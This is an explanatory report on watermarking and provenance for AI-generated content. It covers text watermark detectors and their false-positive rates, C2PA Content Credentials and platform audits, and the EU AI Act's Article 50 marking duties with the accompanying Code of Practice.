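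A company can deal with this by running its own key on a sample of unmarked text and choosing a threshold that only 1% of the sample exceeds. This calibration works as long as later texts resemble the sample. SynthID-Text's more advanced detector, which learns how to weigh the evidence instead of taking a plain average, depends on calibration because there is no known formula for its false positives. Dao and colleagues calibrated it on ordinary web text. No key was bad on more text from the same collection, but every key was bad on Python code, where the average key wrongly flagged more than a third of the samples. The detector worked for nearly all keys on about half of the 12 collections and failed for nearly all keys on the rest. Calibration also became less reliable when the new text was written some years after the sample, and this detector deteriorated faster than any other they tested.

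These results don't establish how often Google or Anthropic wrongly flags text. Neither company has published the exact details of its detector, and Dao and colleagues only suspect that Google uses the learned version. A company could calibrate its detector separately for code, or set it to give no verdict on code. Google's published software can already return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "not watermarked". Still, people will run a general-purpose detector on essays, reviews, translations and code from many years and places, and no single sample resembles all of them.

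For watermarks whose promised false positive rate does hold on average over keys, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold, one that keeps the average rate over all keys at or below 0.0025%, which is 0.5% of 0.5%. If more than 0.5% of keys had a rate above 0.5%, those keys alone would push the average above 0.0025%. So at least 99.5% of keys must have a rate of 0.5% or less, whatever kind of text is checked.

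In their tests, no key was bad at the stricter threshold. The increase in missed watermarks was small for long texts. At 1,000 tokens, detection fell from 99.8% to 99.3% for the Kirchenbauer method and from 97.8% to 93.4% for SynthID-Text's plain average. Detection falls more for short texts because they contain too little evidence to meet a strict standard. The stricter threshold also can't fix SynthID-Text's learned detector, which has no such guarantee on average.

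### What a positive result means

Even if the false positive rate is exactly 1%, a positive result isn't 99% certain to be right. That depends on how many of the texts carry the watermark in the first place. If b is the share of texts with the mark, d the share of marked texts that the detector finds, and f its false positive rate, then:

share of positive results that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

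This example uses 10,000 texts and a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 10% of the texts are marked, the detector finds 800 of the 1,000 marked texts and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so about 90% of its positive results are right. If only 1% are marked, it finds 80 and wrongly flags 99, so only about 45% of its positive results are right. The table adds three invented detectors based loosely on figures from the tests above.

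| Detection rate | False positive rate | Right if 10% are marked | Right if 1% are marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 90% | 45% |
| 80% | 2% (a bad key) | 82% | 29% |
| 80% | 35% (unsuitable calibration) | 20% | 2% |
| 93% | 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting false positives tenfold evidently improves the reliability of an accusation far more than modestly raising the detection rate. A university that tested 300 unwatermarked essays at a 1% false positive rate would expect three false alarms and have about a 95% chance of at least one.

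The relevant share is also smaller than the share of texts written with AI, because each detector looks for one company's watermark. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) suggests a central service that would pass a text to every participating company's detector. This would make checking much easier for the public. But if five detectors each had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, about 4.9% of unmarked texts would trigger at least one of them, so the service would need stricter thresholds.

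These calculations treat all positive results alike, but the text with 130 green words out of 200 is much stronger evidence than one that barely reaches 117. Someone who knew the score could account for this difference, but OpenAI's detector reports only whether it has found a mark.

A correct positive result also proves less than many people will assume. Anthropic states that its watermark can indicate that Claude was probably involved at some point, but can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original and supplied all the ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate a press release could end up with an AI signature on it. The warning is right about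 translation but probably too strong for light proofreading, since a few corrected commas and verbs contain almost no text that could carry a watermark.

A watermark may be enough for a teacher who has banned AI altogether and only needs to know that a student used it. But it doesn't record what the AI did, which a newspaper needs to know to find out whether a contributor invented an article.

### What a negative result leaves open

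A detector can miss its own company's watermark for several reasons. The text may be too short, as OpenAI's figures show, or its wording may be too predictable. In Anthropic's example, Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia", which leaves no choice of words for embedding a watermark. OpenAI reports substantially lower detection rates in mathematics than in psychology for this reason. Code has the same problem, and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) predicts weaker watermarks on code than on stories. This problem affects factual answers, where hallucination does much of its harm, more than it affects fiction.

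Text may become harder to watermark as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves fewer word choices for a watermark to influence.

Rewriting and translation by someone else also weaken the pattern. In OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% after changes to a quarter of the words. Anthropic thinks light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely, but it gives no figures. Even if part of the pattern survives, it may be too weak to detect. If someone replaces half of the 200 words in the earlier example, the expected number of green words falls from 130 to about 115, just short of the threshold.

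Many texts never had a watermark. Outside the EU, OpenAI doesn't add one unless a developer asks for it. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody can make them keep a watermark on. A detector with Anthropic's key also can't recognise watermarked text from Gemini, even though Anthropic and Google both use versions of SynthID-Text.

A negative result may therefore establish little. In an invented example, people wrote 500 of 1,000 essays and AI wrote the other 500, but only 200 of the AI essays carry the mark that the detector tests for. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector finds no mark in 832 essays, 337 of which AI wrote. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that an essay is by AI only from 50% to about 41%.

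### Why no watermark is permanent

Some of these gaps might close if every company marked its text and detectors improved, but deliberate removal is harder to solve. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without making the content significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two main assumptions, that the person removing the mark can judge the quality of an output and that they can vary the output without lowering its quality.

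The researchers expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved. They also tested their argument on three language-model watermarks and removed all of them with only a minor loss of quality.

Defenders of watermarks can fairly reply that the theorem concerns only whether removal is possible, and that a watermark can still be useful if removal takes effort. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report minutes before a deadline is unlikely to spend time removing one. Lawyers who filed invented cases often hadn't read them, let alone disguised their origin. A watermark is much less useful against an organised propaganda campaign, whose members have good reason to remove it.

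The second reply is that the assumptions may fail. A person who can't follow a long legal argument may not notice that a changed version no longer works. Some cryptographers have proved that watermarks can resist removal if the person removing them knows less about good text than the model does. But that condition is less likely to hold as capable models become available to everyone, because a person can ask another model to judge the text or use an unmarked one to write it from scratch.

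Puccetti concludes that no existing method meets every requirement, partly because watermarks that survive editing also make false marks possible, which can lead people to blame the wrong model.

### Detectors that guess from style

Schools and publishers mostly can't use the companies' watermark detectors on every text, and those detectors wouldn't cover every model. Commercial products such as GPTZero and Pangram work without a watermark key. Their developers train a classifier on many examples of human and AI writing, and it learns which features are more common in each. Anthropic gives the example of the word "quietly", which appears more often in AI writing.

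This approach can detect AI text that has no watermark. Dao and colleagues describe such detectors as extremely successful in many domains. This is evidence against an earlier prediction by Fairoze, Garg and Jha that any detector of this kind would make many errors as models became more realistic. So far, AI writing evidently still has enough distinctive patterns for software to recognise.

But a habit of style is weaker evidence than a match with a secret key, because people can have the same habit. Nothing in the design of these detectors limits how often they wrongly flag human writing. Developers measure the false positive rate on a test collection, and that rate may not hold for other writing. According to Dao and colleagues, GPTZero's own report gives its highest false positive rate for short documents, and Pangram's latest version flags some peer reviews that people wrote and then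 polished with AI. They also report that older detectors were much more likely to flag an essay by a non-native English speaker. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew its own style-based detector, which was not accurate enough.

A watermark detector that depends on calibration has much the same weakness as a style detector, since both rely on a sample that may not resemble the text being tested. Unlike the designers of a style detector, a watermark's designers can avoid this weakness by choosing a test that doesn't need calibration.

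Accusations of cheating have already led to lawsuits. Dao and colleagues cite several, including one in which an executive MBA student who denied using AI sued Yale's School of Management over a year-long suspension. A lawsuit doesn't prove that an accusation was false, and nobody seems to have counted how many students have been falsely accused. But the base-rate arithmetic also applies to style detectors, and it is less favourable to them when their real false positive rate is unknown.

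In 2024 OpenAI worried that its text watermark might be unfair to non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English. The detector would be right that ChatGPT had helped, but a teacher might wrongly conclude that the student's ideas weren't their own.

A watermark test can't clear a falsely accused student either, because text from an unmarked model would also test negative. Records of how the student wrote the text would be better evidence. Puccetti expects schools to make more use of self-contained AI systems that let tutors read logs of what a student asked for and what the AI wrote.

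## Content Credentials and what platforms do with them

Content Credentials record how a file was made, and the record is part of the file. The standard covers images, video, audio and documents such as PDFs, and C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives the current version as 2.4. The record helps viewers only if it stays with the file and someone displays it, and social media platforms have often neither kept it nor displayed it.

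### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera creates the record in four steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, such as the time and the camera model. An AI image generator would include a statement that AI made the picture.
2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the image data, and adds it to the record. This ties the statements to that particular picture.
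3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
4. It attaches a certificate that links the key to a named signer. The viewer's software later checks whether that signer is on a list of trusted ones.

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the signed bundle a manifest. The signer is often a company or a device rather than the person who made the picture.

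A toy hash shows how the second step works. It adds up an image's pixel values and keeps the last two digits. Three pixels with values 12, 200 and 45 add up to 257, so the code is 57. If someone changes the last pixel to 46, the code becomes 58 and no longer matches the record. This hash is easy to fool, since 13, 199 and 45 also give 57. Real hash functions produce much longer codes and make it practically impossible to find a second picture with the same code.

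When the newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph, the image data change and the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program adds a second manifest, with a new hash, a statement about the crop and its own signature, and keeps the first one as history. C2PA recommends adding manifests only at significant moments, such as when someone creates or exports a file, because signing takes work and a shorter history is easier to check. A program can also delete an earlier statement, such as the photographer's location, but the new manifest must record the deletion.

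A reader who opens the picture on the newspaper's website may see a small "Cr" icon that leads to this history. Anyone can also check a file by uploading it to a free site.

### What each result means

C2PA's guidance distinguishes a record that is intact from one that is also signed by a trusted signer. A check can also fail in two ways, so there are four possible results.

| Result | What the software found | What a viewer may conclude |
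|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The record is intact and the signer is on the trust list | The named signer signed these statements, and the file has not changed since |
| Valid only | The record is intact but the signer is not on the list | The file has not changed since someone signed it, but that could be anyone |
| Invalid | The signature or the hash does not match | The file or record changed after signing, perhaps through ordinary resaving, so the statements are no longer reliable |
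| Absent | There is no record | Almost nothing, since the file may never have had a record or may have lost it |

A trusted record, the best result, is good evidence that a certain camera took the flood photograph at a certain time, but it does not show that the picture is truthful. The caption may name the wrong town, or the photographer may have framed one deep puddle to look like a flooded street. A PDF full of invented case law could also have a trusted record.

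In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so the warning comes from one of the standard's supporters.

A record can still help expose a false caption. If a post says the flood happened yesterday but the signed date is three years old, the viewer has good reason to doubt the post.

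An accurate record can mislead if a website shows too little of it. Suppose an editor uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from the sky in a photo of a real flood. The record correctly lists the AI edit, but a label that reads only "AI" would make readers doubt the flood was real. Young and colleagues recommend showing where in the picture the edit occurred and, if possible, a small copy of the original.

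### When a trusted signer signs something false

The signature protects statements from later changes, but whether they were true when signed depends partly on how secure the signing software is. Young and colleagues consider signing in a well-run data centre the most secure. Modern phones also offer fairly good protection. Personal computers are much harder to secure because their owners control everything that runs on them, and simple cameras without security hardware can't provide high confidence.

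Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can show the security level of the signing device or program. Young and colleagues point out that there was still no guidance on how to present these levels to the public.

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in late August 2025 and suspended the feature in September because of a security flaw. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer who found the flaw got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued for the feature and told customers that their signed images no longer counted as proof of provenance. As a result, genuine photographs lost their credentials too.

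Images from the affected cameras still passed after the certificates were revoked, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. The images correctly failed once the photographer turned that check on. The reliability of a trusted result therefore depends on the checker's information about which signers still deserve trust.

C2PA now tests products before listing them as conforming to the standard. The programme began in June 2025. By mid-May 2026 it had approved 54 products from 31 companies, and more than 120 others were interested in joining. Companies can still use the standard without passing the test, but other software may not recognise their records.

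### What platforms did with marked files

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora app and posted it on eight social platforms with the default settings. They had first confirmed that its Content Credentials record contained the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". According to their article, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), all eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube showed a notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

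One video can't establish a failure rate, and the test went beyond what some companies had promised. Meta and Pinterest had said they would label AI images, but not video. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to use Content Credentials to label AI video. The removal of the record is the more serious finding because it left viewers unable to check the file themselves.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

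A platform that shows no label may still have read the record. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. He expected them to display more of it in the following months.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC, the standards body for news media, published some of the results, broken down by the tool that made the content.

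| Platform | AI content labelled | Results by generating tool |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Labelled everything from OpenAI and Google, but missed Meta AI |
| Pinterest | 67% | Labelled everything from OpenAI and recognised Meta AI, but missed Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled everything from OpenAI, but missed images from Meta AI |
| TikTok | About 33% | Missed images from Meta AI |
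| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Recognised some images from Meta AI |

LinkedIn and Pinterest had the same score but missed different files. If each of the three companies' tools supplied a third of the files, missing one company entirely would produce a score of 67%. A platform that could read everything either of them could read would have labelled all the files.

Every platform except Instagram improved on its October result. Google's tools were also adding records more consistently, so part of the improvement may come from better marking rather than from platforms reading the records better. The device used to upload a file also affected the result, which suggests that some records disappeared before the platform could read them.

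Indicator posted only AI content, so its audits measured missed labels but not how often platforms put an AI label on a real photograph.

Later evidence is more limited. *Digital Provenance*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites a June 2026 test in which only three of nine major platforms automatically accepted files with Content Credentials. The obstacles included old publishing systems and limits on file transfers, so the nine may not all have been social networks, and the result can't be compared directly with Indicator's.

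### Why the record disappears

Platforms usually convert an uploaded picture into smaller copies that load quickly on phones. If the conversion software copies only the image, the record is lost. Copying the old record too wouldn't help much, because the new image data wouldn't match the record's hash and the record would become invalid.

A platform can avoid this by checking the record before it converts the file, then attaching a new record with its own signature. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this. They also want users to be able to download the full history. A label alone is weaker because the viewer has to take the platform's word for it.

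Companies also put the information in different places. OpenAI and Google include it in a signed C2PA record, while Meta AI uses IPTC's Digital Source Type, an ordinary metadata field. In the March audit, LinkedIn appeared to read only the signed record and Instagram only the ordinary field. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex version of the C2PA record.

IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places. This should lead to more labels, but the ordinary field has no signature, so anyone can change it without leaving a trace. Young and colleagues want platforms to distinguish between secure and insecure information. An unsigned statement may be good enough for a harmless AI illustration, but not for a photograph that could start a riot.

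Some platforms leave disclosure largely to the person who posts, but someone who wants to deceive people has no reason to disclose. In February 2026, Young and colleagues compared how platforms displayed an image that Microsoft's design tool had made and signed. LinkedIn showed the credentials automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the user chose to add one.

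### Finding a lost record again

C2PA and Microsoft both propose backing up the record with two other techniques. The first is an invisible watermark containing an identification number, which software can use to look up a stored copy of the record. The second is a fingerprint, a code that software computes from how the picture looks. Unlike the hash in the signed record, a fingerprint is meant to stay the same after small changes to the picture. It also doesn't require adding anything to the picture. C2PA calls the combination Durable Content Credentials.

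Young and colleagues worked out what could happen if a company used all three techniques, created and signed the file in a secure data centre, and stored everything needed to look up the record. A checker would look for the attached record, then the watermark, then a matching fingerprint. They identified 60 combinations of results. The breakdown below sorts their full list by the evidence that decides each case.

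| Best evidence found | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attached record that matches the file exactly | 16 | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored record matching the file exactly | 4 | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored record, but the file has changed | 10 | Low |
| A fingerprint match only | 18 | Lowest |
| Nothing usable | 12 | None |

Some combinations are far more common than others, so the 20 high-confidence combinations do not amount to a success rate of one in three. Young and colleagues expect most files to have nothing usable until more companies adopt the standard.

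The second and third rows show that the repair works fully only when the image data is unchanged. If a service deletes the record from the flood photograph but leaves the image data alone, the watermark leads to the stored record, the hash matches, and the viewer can have full confidence again. If a social platform has also compressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hash won't match, so the checker can't tell harmless compression from a change to the picture's meaning.

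C2PA's guidance suggests that the combination could make a record recoverable wherever the file goes. Even if it does, a recovered record often won't be enough to verify the copy the viewer sees. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default and that investigators get access to the rest. Under that advice, many compressed copies on social media would still appear without a verified history, unless the platform had checked the original upload and signed its own copy.

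Fingerprints are weaker because two different pictures can have the same one, so a person has to review each possible match. They are also expensive to store and search on a large scale. Young and colleagues still consider them useful in investigations where the stakes justify the work. They expect that highly capable attackers, such as those working for governments, can defeat all three techniques.

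Detectors, which guess from an image itself whether AI made it, could help with files that never had a provenance record. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors might be about 95% accurate on images from known generators when nobody has tried to fool them, but they cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70%. They also warn that as a detector improves, people trust it more, so its remaining mistakes do more damage. The same could happen with chatbots as they become more accurate.

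The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether Microsoft itself would follow the report's recommendations.

### Whether supporters promise too much

According to Rubinlake, the American research organisation RAND warns in *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security* against overpromising what provenance systems can do for security. Rubinlake also cites RAND when it advises organisations to write down what provenance does and does not prove before they rely on it.

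The field tests give some support to this warning. A company can truthfully say that it adds a tamper-evident record to every video, even though most viewers will never see the record. The term "tamper-evident" is also easy to misunderstand. C2PA states that its design can reveal unauthorised changes but offers no protection against someone removing the record completely.

Some researchers have also challenged the narrower promise that the system can reveal changes. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the security of the standard and of products that use it. The team included researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency. A formal analysis of the standard used mathematical models to test whether its security goals always hold. According to Rubinlake's summary, the analysis found that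 the current specifications do not achieve the goals they claim, and warned that relying on them too early could mislead the public and policymakers.

Supporters mostly accept that the system has limits but think it is worth using. C2PA acknowledges in its 2026 guidance that no single technique is sufficient. The U.S. Department of Defense's guidance document *Content Credentials* calls the field "nascent and rapidly evolving" but urges organisations to start preparing now.

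Mounir Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, makes a stronger case, though not as a direct reply to RAND. Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells image authentication, and agrees that authentication is "not a silver bullet". But AI systems increasingly help to decide insurance claims and even drone strikes, often from images. Ibrahim argues that authenticating images at capture gives these systems a firmer basis, because it verifies where an image came from and whether anyone has altered it.

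The argument for Content Credentials is strongest where one organisation controls the whole process. An insurer can ask customers to photograph a damaged car with a particular app, check the record when the photo arrives, and send an inspector if the check fails. The photo can reach the insurer without being compressed along the way, and the insurer knows which signer to expect. A stranger's video on a social network has none of these advantages. In the case of a drone strike, even a perfect record would show only that the image was unaltered, and the person in it might still not be the intended target.

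### Privacy

A record that lets viewers trace a picture can also identify the person who made it. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, which generally supports rules on AI transparency. A documentary filmmaker captures evidence of wrongdoing by a company and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. The record could reveal her identity, even though she never used AI.

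C2PA (2025) describes adoption of the standard as opt-in and includes privacy and human rights among its requirements. But the filmmaker in the scenario uses the software because her distributors require it. Adoption can become compulsory in practice once employers, publishers or insurers insist on it.

The core standard doesn't require a record to name a person, and a signature from a camera or a company can be enough. Microsoft's researchers are working on ways to hide the signer's identity while keeping the record verifiable. Microsoft has released an open-source prototype of the techniques that protect privacy most, which range from pseudonyms to stronger forms of anonymity.

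Durable credentials make the problem harder. If the filmmaker's software also added a watermark, deleting the record from her file might not protect her, because the watermark could lead back to a stored copy. The feature that restores records accidentally lost on social networks can therefore also undermine a legitimate decision to stay anonymous. Whether the watermark would expose her depends on what the stored record contains and who can search the database.

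### Honest pictures without a record

Most genuine photographs have no Content Credentials, since most cameras and phones in use don't add them. C2PA nevertheless advises people to treat content with missing credentials "cautiously". This is sensible for an organisation that expects a record, such as the insurer, but members of the public who followed the advice would doubt most genuine photographs.

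A missing record is stronger evidence that a photograph is fake when more genuine photographs have records. Suppose there are 1,000 genuine photographs and 1,000 fakes, and none of the fakes has a record. If 5% of the genuine photographs have one, 950 don't, so about 49% of the pictures without a record are genuine, and a missing record is almost no evidence of fakery. If 90% of the genuine photographs have one, only 100 don't, so about 9% of the pictures without a record are genuine.

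As more people use the standard, it becomes more reasonable to suspect a picture without a record, which leaves honest people whose pictures still lack one worse off. They are likely to include people with cheap or old phones and those who remove identifying information for their own safety. Young and colleagues are particularly concerned about citizens who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. Secure signing may also be hardest to get where the internet connection is poor or interrupted.

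Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of content without a record as credentials spread. They recommend teaching people what a missing record means and studying how best to display it. If scepticism does grow, they suggest that checking tools might show an explicit notice that a picture's origin can't be established, so that viewers look for other evidence. For a video of an abuse, that evidence could include other recordings of the event, witness statements, or buildings in the background that match a known street.

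## The European duty to mark AI content, and whether labels change belief

Most companies that adopted Content Credentials did so by choice, but marking AI content is now a legal duty in the European Union. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required it since 2 August 2026. The article concerns where content came from, so a text can comply fully and still be false.

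### Who has to do what

The law distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses an AI system for professional purposes, as an advertising agency does when it makes a video with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the duties as follows.

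| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | It is obvious |
| Mark AI-generated or altered audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Providers | Help with standard editing; changes that don't substantially alter the original |
| Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features | Deployers | None beyond crime-fighting |
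| Label deepfakes | Deployers | A lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
| Label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | A person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Every duty also has an exception for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

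People who use AI in a personal capacity aren't deployers, so they don't have to label what they post, even deepfakes on social media. The company whose tool made the content still has to mark the file. Social platforms that only host other people's content aren't deployers either, so Article 50 doesn't oblige them to preserve marks and labels, though the European Commission "strongly encouraged" them to. This is a serious gap, because all eight platforms in the Washington Post's test removed the Content Credentials from an AI video. Other EU law, such as the Digital Services Act, may require more of platforms.

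The duty to mark AI content applies to open-source systems but not to computer code, even when the code includes comments in ordinary language. Providers therefore don't have to mark one of the kinds of text that are hardest to watermark.

The law also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. Anthropic has responded by watermarking text worldwide, while OpenAI does so by default only in the EU. California, China, India and South Korea have adopted their own marking rules, so a company that sells everywhere has to decide whether to build one marking system or several.

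Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). For companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, the limit is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €200 million could be fined at most €6 million.

### Four more months for older systems

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, delayed other rules and partly postponed Article 50. It added a paragraph to Article 111 that gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty if their systems were on the market before 2 August.

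The extra time applied only to the marking duty in Article 50. From August, chatbots already on sale still had to identify themselves as AI. An agency that published a deepfake in September had to label it, even if the tool that made it didn't yet have to mark the file. Generators launched after 2 August got no extra time. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments came into force only on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The grace period is now over, so the marking duty applies to both old and new systems.

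### Two layers of marks, or one for plain text

Article 50 requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't name a method. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drew it up as independent experts, with input from industry, researchers and civil society.

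The Code starts from the position that no single technique is good enough for content that can spread online. Companies that sign therefore put two layers into images, audio, video and formatted documents such as PDFs:

- a signed, time-stamped statement in the file's metadata that AI generated or altered the content
- an invisible watermark in the content itself, which may survive if the metadata is lost

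The Code doesn't name a standard for the first layer, but IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's criteria. Companies may add fingerprints or a log of what their system produced, but neither is enough alone. One layer can be enough for a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if nobody can export its output.

Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is acceptable. Text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, doesn't need a watermark either, because current methods can't mark it with even basic reliability. Many chatbot answers are shorter than this. The experts expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

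They also list paraphrasing and translation among the ordinary changes that marks should withstand. OpenAI's tests showed that text watermarks fall far short of this. The words "to the extent technically feasible" make the requirement possible to meet but leave open how much failure the authorities will accept.

### What detectors have to offer

Providers also have to give people a way to detect the marks. Under the Code, detection is free and should be open to anyone who may come across the content. Small providers may charge for very heavy use, but not when the user is a media organisation, fact-checker, researcher or school. Providers have to state whether a result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, and delete the uploaded content straight after the check.

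Watermark detectors for plain text are the main exception. Because they are less reliable, a company may restrict them to verified experts until better methods become standard. Anthropic's private preview and OpenAI's restriction of access to approved researchers fit this pattern. The restriction makes a teacher less likely to treat a weak result as proof, but it also leaves most readers of a marked text unable to detect the mark.

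Bontcheva and colleagues ask companies to measure error rates on varied samples and show that the rates are low, but they set no maximum. False positive rates of 1% and 0.01% could both count as "low", but if a university checked 10,000 unmarked essays, the first would produce about 100 false alarms and the second about one. Until the authorities endorse common tests, companies may use their own.

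By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a common way of sending queries, a shared detector, or a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that indicates which company's detector to use. A signpost avoids most of the extra false alarms that come from running every company's detector on the same text, but editing could destroy it too.

### The label people see

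Machine-readable marks are for software. Deployers must also add a label that people can see or hear to deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text. The Code provides a free EU icon based on the letters "AI", with versions that add "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED". Companies can use their own design if it meets the same specifications.

Viewers should be able to recognise the label at once, without clicking. On a video, it appears at the start, after any advertising break, and at regular intervals where possible, since many people join late or see only a clip. An audio deepfake begins with a short spoken notice. For text, the label can go near the headline. The notice the Washington Post found in YouTube's video description would fall well short of these rules.

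A film or satirical programme can put the notice somewhere less intrusive, such as the credits, as long as people can still see it in time. An exhibition can print the notice on the ticket.

The exception for edited text matters more, because it could cover most AI-assisted journalism. Established media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Others need a written policy and a named person or organisation that takes responsibility, though they don't have to document each review. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, the Commission's guidelines describe human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, so skimming the text isn't enough. If nobody kept a record, an outside authority will find it hard to tell whether such an examination took place.

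### Who has signed, and what signing is worth

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the Code's two parts, according to the European Commission (2026). The part for providers had 103 signatories and the part for deployers had 219, so 56 had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the part for providers. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, and the Chinese company Alibaba aren't on the list, but they have the same legal duties as everyone else if they offer generators in the EU.

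The number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage. Many are small consultancies, and OpenAI or Google alone probably produces more content than most of the others combined. A signature is also only a promise, and the list doesn't show whether anyone's marks work.

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate. A company that signs can point to the Code's measures when an authority asks how it complies. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are good enough, and the Commission warns that authorities in different countries may assess them separately. This gives companies a reason to sign, but the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union state that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company complies. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding either, and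 only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

After the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. These systems should include the best-known chatbots. National authorities supervise most other systems.

### A fake politician and a fake court case

Suppose a realistic AI video shows a politician announcing that she will abolish the state pension, though she never said this. The European marking duties depend on who made the video and why.

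| Who | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| The company whose tool generated the video | Mark the file and make the mark detectable |
| A campaign agency that made it for a client | Label it clearly by the time anyone first sees it |
| A private person who made it and posted it in a personal capacity | None |
| A platform that only hosts it | None, though the Commission encourages it to keep the marks |

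If everyone with a duty complies, viewers of the agency's version learn that the announcement is AI-made, but viewers of the private person's version may see no label. If the platform has also removed the metadata, the watermark is the only mark that remains.

The duty to label under Article 50 depends on whether a recording is fake, regardless of whether the statements in it are true. The agency must label its AI video of the politician even if she reads out her party's real pension policy word for word. A genuine recording of her lying about pensions needs no label.

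In the second example, a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back, and it replies in 120 words, citing a court decision that doesn't exist. Article 50 requires the provider to make sure the tenant knows the chatbot is an AI system. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, although the European Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary for riskier subjects, including legal help. The reply is too short to need a watermark under the Code, and it doesn't need a visible label because nobody has published it. The provider has therefore met its duties in full, even though the reply contains a false citation.

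A longer reply would carry a watermark, and a detector could confirm that the chatbot wrote it, but the tenant still could not tell from this whether the reply was accurate.

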